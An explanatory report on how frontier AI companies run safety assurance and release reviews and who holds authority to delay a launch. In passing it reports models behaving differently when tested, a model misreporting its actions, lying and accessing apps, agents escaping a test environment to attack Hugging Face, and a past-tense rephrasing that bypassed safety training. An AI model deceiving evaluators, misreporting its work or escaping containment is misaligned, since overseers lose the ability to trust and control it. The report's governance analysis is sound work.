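# How AI companies organise safety assurance, and what happens when it slows a release

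## What is AI assurance, and why does it conflict with release dates?

AI assurance is the work of gathering and checking evidence that an AI system, and the organisation behind it, meet stated safety requirements, and reporting the result to whoever decides what happens to the system. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) gives a general account of the idea. The trade association techUK, in *Ensuring responsible AI development*, describes that account as a form of accountancy, in which someone measures something about a system, process, product or organisation, evaluates the measurement, and communicates it. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, lists the techniques in the British guide, which range from risk assessments and bias audits to formal verification (mathematical proof that software has a given property).

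The comparison with accountancy is fairly good. Accountants let lenders and shareholders find out whether a firm is profitable and act on the answer, but they don't make the firm profitable.

Safety research, by contrast, makes a model safer. Finding a way to train a model not to deceive its users is safety research, while measuring how often the finished model still deceives them, and telling the chief executive, is assurance. Compliance means meeting a rule, usually a law. A company can comply with every law and still have thin evidence that its model is safe, because the law may not cover the relevant risk. For this reason, the large AI companies document compliance separately. OpenAI (2026) publishes one document on how its practices line up with Californian and European law, and another on how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.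 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise leaves statutory definitions to "separate compliance frameworks". The line between voluntary practice and compliance can shift, though. The research organisation GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that voluntary company rules have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Most of the "stated safety requirements" in the definition above come from companies' safety frameworks, which are their published rules for testing their strongest models and for what must be in place before anyone uses or releases them. The rules mostly take an if-then form. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, if a model reaches a "High" threshold of dangerous capability, the company does not deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety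 Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR found that twelve companies had a framework. Nine of the twelve included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

The few companies that matter most here are the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds Gemini. Meta trains its own models and builds them into its apps, which include Facebook and Instagram. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes the Grok chatbot. Microsoft and Amazon also publish safety frameworks, and they sell other developers' models alongside their own.

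The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, is the broadest current account of how the whole activity fits together. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide risk management into identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the process. They put governance at the centre because it connects the other three to decisions. Assurance falls mainly under analysis and governance, because it produces the evidence and takes it to the person who decides. They also warn that evidence on how well any of these practices work in the real world remains limited.

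### One model, from the end of training to launch

Take an imaginary model, Heron, whose makers have told customers to expect it in eight weeks. Training has just finished.

Assurance starts with testing. Evaluators measure Heron's most dangerous capabilities, such as whether it can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and how it tends to behave, such as whether it stays within the task a user gave it. Red-teamers attack the model by trying to talk it past its safeguards. The company then compares the results with the thresholds in its safety framework.

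On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After further evaluations, it had concluded by 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the threshold because, with the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation, which required the company to put stronger safeguards in place.

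Good safety test results are harder to interpret than bad ones. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and behave differently when tested, and that researchers have bypassed safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. When a red team finds no problems, the model may be safe, or the team may have had too little time or access.

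While the tests run, Heron's makers want to start using it themselves. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, including before public release, and it tends to face a lower bar than release does. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in September 2026 that the company wants its models to be safe in both settings but applies "an extremely high bar" when it ships to users. A model can do damage before customers use it, though, and the same article mentions an experimental OpenAI model that got into Australia's health system database. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns controls to each stage: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against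 large-scale misuse after public release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment. So Heron may need approval for internal use weeks before approval for public release.

Someone then has to judge from the results whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, is acceptable. Suppose Heron did worryingly well on the biology tests, the company added a filter that blocks dangerous questions, and outside testers got past the filter in three attempts out of a thousand. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how many people would try, what they could do with Heron's replies, and how quickly the company would notice them. Bengio and colleagues observe that safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk, and that no established mechanism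 exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. The assessment of residual risk therefore rests on expert opinion, and experts can disagree.

The opinion goes into a written case. Other safety-critical industries use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Anthropic's August 2026 report is close to a safety case. Its section on misaligned models (models whose behaviour departs from what their makers intend) rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It then lists limitations, including the possibility that the models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report even includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, the model family being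 assessed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The last step is approval. At OpenAI, a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the reports, assesses the residual risk and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the safety framework, make the final decision. Banks divide the equivalent duties among product teams, a risk function and internal audit, in what they call the three lines model. A model's release review is the sequence of tests, reports and approvals it goes through before launch.

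On Heron's launch day, the company publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran and the safeguards it put in place. Anthropic's Risk Reports instead come out every three to six months, and each covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models.

Assurance continues after release, because earlier tests cannot reveal everything that users will do. Iterative deployment means releasing a system in steps, perhaps to a small group of vetted users first, and using what the company learns from real use to improve the safeguards. This is a sensible response to the weakness of laboratory tests, but it also gives the product team an argument for releasing sooner, since some evidence can only come from users. The safety staff and the product team will disagree about how much evidence the company needs before the first step.

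### Why the work lands on the deadline

Most of Heron's assurance had to wait until the model was finished. Companies do test early versions during training, but those results become outdated as the model changes. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, so a model can change a good deal in its last weeks of development. The judgement of residual risk depends on the final test results, the written case depends on that judgement, and approval depends on the written case. If training overruns by three weeks and the launch date does not move, the eight weeks for assurance become five. If evaluators then find a fault, engineers must fix it and the evaluators must redo part of their work.

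Assurance work also has no natural end. Without a numerical limit to meet, another week of testing could always add something, so staff have to negotiate when to stop, and the launch date is the only fixed number they have.

Delay is also most expensive at this point, because the company has already paid for the training, told its customers and booked computing capacity, while its rivals are releasing models of their own. Releases came quickly in 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and two sister models, Sol and Luna, later that month, with a successor planned for October (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). When Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart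 (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Running safeguards also takes computing power. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as what it was monitoring.

Anyone in the company can look up those costs, but the benefit of more testing is much harder to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another fortnight of testing would cut the chance of a serious incident in Heron's first year from 3% to 2%. Out of 100 such launches, 97 would have no incident even without the extra tests, two would have one despite them, and one would avoid an incident because of them. That last launch would look just like the 97 that were never going to have an incident.

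Much of the benefit also goes to people outside the company. If the incident would do $2 billion of damage and the company would pay for a quarter of it, the fortnight is worth $20 million to society (1% of $2 billion) but only $5 million to the company. A delay that costs $10 million in sales would then benefit society overall but lose the company money. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an ordinary market failure, in which the price of making a product doesn't include all of its costs to other people. They add that a firm which delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

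The invented numbers leave out the harm that a public failure does to a company's reputation, which can be large. They also fit some cases worse than others. When a test catches a model misreporting its own actions, the safety team has definite evidence to show the chief executive, as happened before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The team will find it far harder to win a delay when the tests have found nothing yet and it can only argue that they need more time.

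Anthropic's policy concedes that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and the company publishes safety goals and grades itself against them partly to make itself give that work higher priority. Another remedy is to start assurance earlier. OpenAI now thinks that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. That would leave less work for the final weeks before a release, but the conflict would remain because delaying training also delays the product. OpenAI paused such training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it tightened its security, and it acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research.

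Still, OpenAI did pause and Anthropic did postpone, so commercial pressure alone does not determine whether a company delays a release. Someone in each company was able to accept a sure loss now for a benefit that might never be visible, and chose to. Delays therefore depend on both who has the authority to delay a model and what makes them use it. A safety officer may have a formal veto but never feel able to use it, and a chief executive who could stop any launch may have strong reasons not to.

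## Who is in charge of AI safety at the leading companies, and whom do they report to?

At each company, only a few people have the authority to delay a model. Anthropic concentrates that authority in two people, OpenAI has a committee of part-time directors that can make executives delay a release, and Google DeepMind and Microsoft rely more on councils of senior staff. It matters whom a safety chief reports to, because that person usually controls the chief's budget and hears the appeal when the chief loses an argument with a product team.

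Names and titles go out of date quickly in this field. Within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost its head of safety, merged its safety and research teams, and moved its Head of Preparedness to other work.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's senior safety post is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024. The policy in force since 8 July 2026 describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff", so the duties pass to whoever holds the post.

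Anthropic gives the RSO six duties:

- approving decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, to check that they are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports that someone may have broken the policy
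- making judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies
- proposing changes to the policy

The contract duty can give the officer a say before there is any deadline. Suppose a sales team at Heron's maker wanted to promise the model to a drug company by June, with some biology filters switched off. The officer could object while the contract was still a draft.

The job now involves more interpretation. Anthropic used to tie each capability threshold to a predefined set of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. Since version 3.0 of the policy took effect in February 2026, Anthropic has instead recommended that a developer make a strong argument that its models will not lead to catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. The RSO and the chief executive have to decide whether a given argument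 is strong enough.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) helps to write the rules, interprets them, applies them to each model, and hears complaints that the company has broken them. Anthropic has some safeguards against this concentration of duties. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the RSO, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient is a board member. Every quarter, the board receives an update on all such reports, substantiated or not. At least 200 employees also see the final Risk Reports without redactions, so they can spot claims that don't match what they know. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026).

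The breaches Anthropic has publicly described were fairly small. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, the company reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The missing techniques were probably the more serious lapse, because a model looks safer than it is when testers haven't pushed it hard enough.

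Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, approve Risk Reports together and send their decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the trust. The policy does not name a superior for the officer.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect a majority of the company's board and may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The first five trustees, in 2023, included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who left the trust in 2024 and has since joined OpenAI's safety committee. Later additions include Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. The trust influences the company mainly by choosing directors. In April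 2026, Anthropic expanded the trust's direct role in safety by letting it request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and by formally requiring regular briefings for trustees. The trust and the board must both approve a Risk Report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what other available models pose.

Anthropic's filing to go public, on 26 October 2026, added another layer of control. Fortune reported that month that a single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's choice of directors. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control lapses only when fewer than three of them have been left in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date,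 but it can be changed by amendment.

Public shareholders would therefore have almost no way to force either faster releases or more caution. Amodei and Kaplan are both co-founders, so if Kaplan still holds the RSO post, the two people who sign off on Anthropic's risk decisions both belong to the group behind the controlling share. In that case, the trust is the main check on them from outside that group, and it acts mostly through the directors it elects.

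### OpenAI's safety posts, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's arrangements have changed much more often. In 2023 it set up a Preparedness team, first led by Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to work out whether its models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them. That December the company adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which established both the team and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. The company later moved Madry to a role in AI reasoning, and other researchers left the team soon afterwards, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*.

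Preparedness was one of several safety teams at OpenAI, and most of the others did not last. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* traces their history. OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in 2023 and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power, then dissolved it in May 2024 after both its leaders left. It disbanded the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. A Mission Alignment team followed and lasted 16 months, until February 2026.

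In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework and gave a central role to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI describes the SAG as a cross-functional group of its own leaders that oversees the framework and recommends the level and type of safeguards a model needs. Its responsibilities include deciding which threats to plan for, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Because its members come from several parts of the company, the group can outlast any one team, but they have other jobs and depend on others to do the testing.

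OpenAI advertised for a new Head of Preparedness in December 2025, with base pay of up to $555,000 a year. Tang (2026) reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, filled the post on 3 February with Dylan Scandinaro. Scandinaro had worked at Anthropic since May 2025 and before that at Google DeepMind. Altman wrote that he and Scandinaro would work closely on changes needed "across our entire company", which suggests a wider role than running tests.

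For a few months OpenAI had both a Head of Preparedness and a Head of Safety Systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from May 2026, lists both among those who may propose changes to it, along with the SAG, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department runs the process for updating the document. Alongside the safety staff there is a separate line of legal responsibility, which is split by territory. One American subsidiary is responsible for compliance with California's law on frontier AI, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the European Union's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees the most serious risks for European purposes.

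Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. It has a smaller role in the compliance document, where its recommendations are one input, along with those of outside experts, to OpenAI's written justification for accepting a risk. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that this difference matters because violating the compliance document exposes OpenAI to penalties under Californian law. If the group is right, the SAG's stronger role depends on a voluntary policy. OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework alongside the compliance document.

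Wired reported on 10 July 2026 that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving and that the company was merging its safety and research teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) summarises the memo that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, sent to staff. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, and all the safety teams would report to her. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Chen justified the merger by saying that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety harder to coordinate. He also wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. Critics of the merger replied that a safety team inside research has less leverage to block a product.

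Judging by her title, Glaese works in the research organisation that Chen leads, so Jain most likely reports to Glaese, Glaese to Chen, and Chen to Altman. Jain's role was "interim" in July, but in August a spokesperson called her "our head of safety", and by September she was speaking publicly as head of safety systems.

OpenAI issued the August statement in response to a dispute over whether its Preparedness team still existed. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and gave its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI replied on 18 August that it had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026)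 includes both versions. Its editors admit that they should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and note that the two sides agree about the arrangement itself.

Both sides accept that the work now has several subject leads under Jain, and that Scandinaro has moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself, about five months after becoming Head of Preparedness. OpenAI's reply did not name a successor. Whether or not the result counts as a team, the lowest-ranking person whose work covers all the severe risks now appears to be Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems. The SAG covers them all too, but it is a committee.

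The SAG was still in place in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees. They addressed an open letter to the SAG, the Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council as the groups responsible for overseeing safety. Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their former jobs in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Jasmine Wang had co-led the programme for writing safety cases, and Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluation group, in an investigation of OpenAI's most serious safety incident. The three deny wrongdoing. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned at around the same time, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. These posts are a level or two below the ones on an organisation chart, but the people in them gather and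 write up much of the evidence that senior people judge.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the board and sits above the executives. The company created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Its first members were Bret Taylor, who chaired the board, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August. Altman stepped down in September, which removed a conflict of interest, because he had been helping to oversee his own decisions. Kolter became chair that month, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members.

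The committee's place in the company changed when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and appoints all of its directors. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board but oversees safety and security practices at both organisations. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's. All the other directors at the time of the restructuring, including Altman, took seats on both boards.

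As part of the restructuring, OpenAI also made promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters. Kolter has the right to attend all meetings of the for-profit board and to see the information it receives on safety decisions. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes him as saying that the committee can request delays to a release until the company meets certain conditions. Kolter later testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested delays twice.

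In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. He remains an adviser to the government's AI standards centre, where he will recuse himself from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining neither endorses nor criticises the company's safety practices. If none of the earlier members has left, the committee now has five members: Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Christiano.

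Like Kolter, Christiano is only an observer on the company's board. OpenAI had committed to having a second director who serves solely on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring, and his appointment seems to meet that condition about seven weeks early. The change is modest because a majority of the committee (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) still sits on both boards, and so helps run the company whose releases it reviews.

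Staffing may be the bigger weakness. The committee's five members are all part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grant-making and general operations. The Foundation had not appointed a chief executive either. Without staff, the directors have to rely on the company's account of its own models, and they can only ask about problems they have heard of. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI revealed that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says the SSC will oversee its investigation, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures.

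It is also unclear to outsiders how far the committee's authority extends. It has the right to approve the company's actions on "safety and security", but OpenAI has not published its definition of those words or the board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. The committee's authority surely covers releasing a model, but it might not cover restarting training after an incident or signing a military contract.

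The Foundation also has money at stake. At the restructuring it received 26% of OpenAI Group, then worth about $130 billion, and Not For Private Gain puts the current value at close to $200 billion. This stake is the Foundation's charitable endowment, and a long delay to an important model could reduce its value. The promise to consider only the mission is meant to keep such interests out of safety decisions, but it relies on directors to set them aside. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, are not allowed to hold the company's stock directly.

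### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI

These four companies rely less on a single safety officer. The names and arrangements that follow come from company documents from 2024 and 2025, and other people may now hold some of the posts.

Google DeepMind divides its AI safety work between two councils. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which studies the most extreme risks from advanced AI and recommends safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Its co-chairs in 2025 were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the company's responsibility work. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, the company's plans for a model that reaches a dangerous capability level go to these councils or to a compliance council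 at Google. The councils rank below Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, and Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's audit and compliance committee oversees major risks for the whole group, so it covers frontier AI along with privacy, competition law and financial reporting.

Microsoft does have a named officer, Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer. She leads the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's internal rules for AI and reviews its most sensitive uses. A Responsible AI Council, led by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, brings together the executives who have to apply those rules. The environmental, social and public policy committee of Microsoft's board oversees the work. Unlike Anthropic's RSO, Crampton is responsible for every AI product her company sells,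 from office software to face recognition, most of which pose no catastrophic risk. Under Microsoft's frontier framework of February 2025, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on the most capable models.

Meta's 2025 framework relies on a central review by senior decision-makers and does not create an independent safety officer. Alexandr Wang, who became chief AI officer that year, leads the laboratories that build Meta's models and reports to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. The board's audit and risk oversight committee can question Zuckerberg, but he controls a majority of shareholder votes.

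SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired in February 2026. The risk management framework that xAI published in August 2025 assigns "risk owners" to individual risks. That puts responsibility close to the engineers who can fix a problem, but the owner of one risk has no obvious authority to hold back a whole model. Musk is at the top of the reporting chain.

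### Companies that only use AI

Most companies don't train frontier models, so their AI governance leads do a different job. A bank that buys access to Claude has to decide whether to use it on loan applications, what data to give it and who checks the answers, but not whether the model should be built.

McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024 for *The state of AI* (2025). Among respondents whose organisations used AI, 28% said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17% said the board was. A smaller share named the chief executive at companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Respondents named two leaders on average, so shared responsibility is normal even without a formal committee. The survey relies on what employees believe about their own companies, and many in large firms may not know who is responsible.

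Below the top level, privacy, legal and compliance teams most often handle AI governance, according to a 2025 report on the profession by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, whose members do much of this work. An AI governance lead in such a company therefore often reports to a general counsel or chief compliance officer, while OpenAI's head of safety systems reports to a vice president of research. Lawyers and compliance officers don't usually have a product to ship, but they may know less about how the technology fails.

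| Company | Senior safety post or body | Superior | Board-level body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSO: Jared Kaplan (appointed October 2024) | None named in the policy; decides jointly with chief executive Dario Amodei | Board of directors, with a majority elected by the LTBT |
| OpenAI | Head of safety systems: Saachi Jain | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | SSC of the OpenAI Foundation's board, chaired by Zico Kolter |
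| OpenAI | SAG (staff committee) | Advises OpenAI's leadership | SSC |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council: Shane Legg; Responsibility and Safety Council: Lila Ibrahim and Helen King (2025) | Chief executive Demis Hassabis | Alphabet's audit and compliance committee |
| Microsoft | Chief responsible AI officer: Natasha Crampton (2025) | Works with the Responsible AI Council under Brad Smith and Kevin Scott | Environmental, social and public policy committee |
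| Meta | Central review by senior decision-makers; chief AI officer: Alexandr Wang (2025) | Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg | Audit and risk oversight committee |
| SpaceXAI | Risk owners for identified risks (2025) | Elon Musk | SpaceX's board |

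## How does a release review work, and who can stop a launch?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together whether the company may release a model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they choose decides, and a committee of directors can step in. Many other people take part in both reviews, but most of them can't stop a release.

People in a release review may have the power to approve a launch, veto it or advise on it, or they may only have a right to be told about it. One way to tell these roles apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. A launch that needs someone's approval waits until that person agrees, while a launch that someone can veto goes ahead unless that person objects. An adviser can also object, but the decision-maker may overrule the objection. Someone with only a right to information learns what the others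 decided, perhaps after the model is public, and needs some other power to act on it.

Requiring someone's approval for a launch, rather than giving them a veto, matters most when that person is far from the daily work, as directors are. The company then has to bring problems to them instead of leaving them to find out on their own.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic makes its formal risk decisions through its Risk Reports. Under its policy, staff experts on each subject assess the risks and write the first draft. For every threat, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they present the test results, describe the safeguards and how well they work, and estimate the remaining risk. They also have to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. These experts formally only advise, but they choose most of the evidence that others will debate.

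Other staff then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The drafters may revise the report in response, but they don't have to satisfy their critics. The internal comments go with the report to the executives and later to the directors, so a researcher who thinks the biology section is too optimistic can get that objection to the board even if the drafters rejected it.

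The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the company can go ahead with its plans for developing and deploying models. The policy seems to let either of them stop a launch by refusing to approve it. But it has no rule for disagreements between them, and it does not prevent the company from replacing an RSO who keeps refusing.

After approving a report, the two executives promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), along with their decision and the internal comments. The directors and trustees only receive information at this point. The board can still overrule or dismiss the chief executive, as corporate boards ordinarily can, but it would have to act on its own initiative after the decision had been made.

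The procedure is stricter when the case for release relies heavily on marginal risk. Suppose Anthropic believed that the industry's models were very dangerous overall, but argued that its own model added little danger because rivals already sold something similar. The board and the trust would then both have to approve the report explicitly. The report would also have to compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors, and describe what the company had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The extra scrutiny makes sense because every company can make this argument at the same time, each citing the others' models.

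The trigger for the extra approvals is weak because Anthropic's executives have to judge whether marginal risk played a "major role" in their own reasoning, and they could avoid the approvals by basing their case on something else. GovAI's researchers suggested requiring board approval for any model above a certain level of capability. That rule would be harder to avoid, but not impossible, because deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can also be subjective. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its research-automation thresholds, but admitted that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

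A second limitation is that Risk Reports don't come out with each launch, so a model released just after one could wait up to six months for its first full report. If the new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model. The RSO also has to approve the relevant deployment decisions. But the policy applies its steps for staff criticism and board notification to Risk Reports, not to these separate analyses. Anthropic may well follow similar steps in practice, but an outsider can't be sure from the policy alone that the board would hear about a particular launch beforehand.

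None of these steps requires Anthropic to stop a launch. GovAI's researchers concluded that version 3.0 of the policy dropped the earlier implied promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. It has kept some commitments to delay that depend on what competitors do, but for most launches the two executives decide whether to pause.

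### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's procedure is in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, and Appendix B sets out who decides what. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. It has since published several new safety practices but apparently no replacement, so version 2 still seems to be in force. OpenAI's May 2026 compliance document also refers readers to Appendix B for details of how it governs deployment.

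OpenAI's rewrite of the framework is later than planned. In version 2, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the higher of its two capability thresholds. GPT-6 Astra reached that threshold before the update, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026 under the existing framework (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

OpenAI reviews every frontier model it plans to release, and also major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If it is unclear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides. Evaluators start with automated tests that have pass marks fixed in advance. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, and give it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats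 the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out.

The test results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert red-teamers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. If the model has crossed the lower threshold, "High", staff describe its safeguards in a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each one, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains.

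The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. Version 2 directs the group to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The group also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendation to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who accepts or rejects the remaining risk and makes the final decision. This person can also decide without the SAG. OpenAI says the group has no ability to "filibuster", meaning it can't hold up a launch by failing to finish its review. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because a committee with no deadline could otherwise block any product without having to justify itself. But the rule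 also removes the only formal power the SAG might have had to stop a launch. The company's leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final call when the group needs one.

The SAG does have authority over some earlier questions. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it interprets the evidence on thresholds. A finding that a model is below "High" means OpenAI doesn't need new safeguards, so an optimistic reading of ambiguous tests could settle the question of safeguards before the final recommendation.

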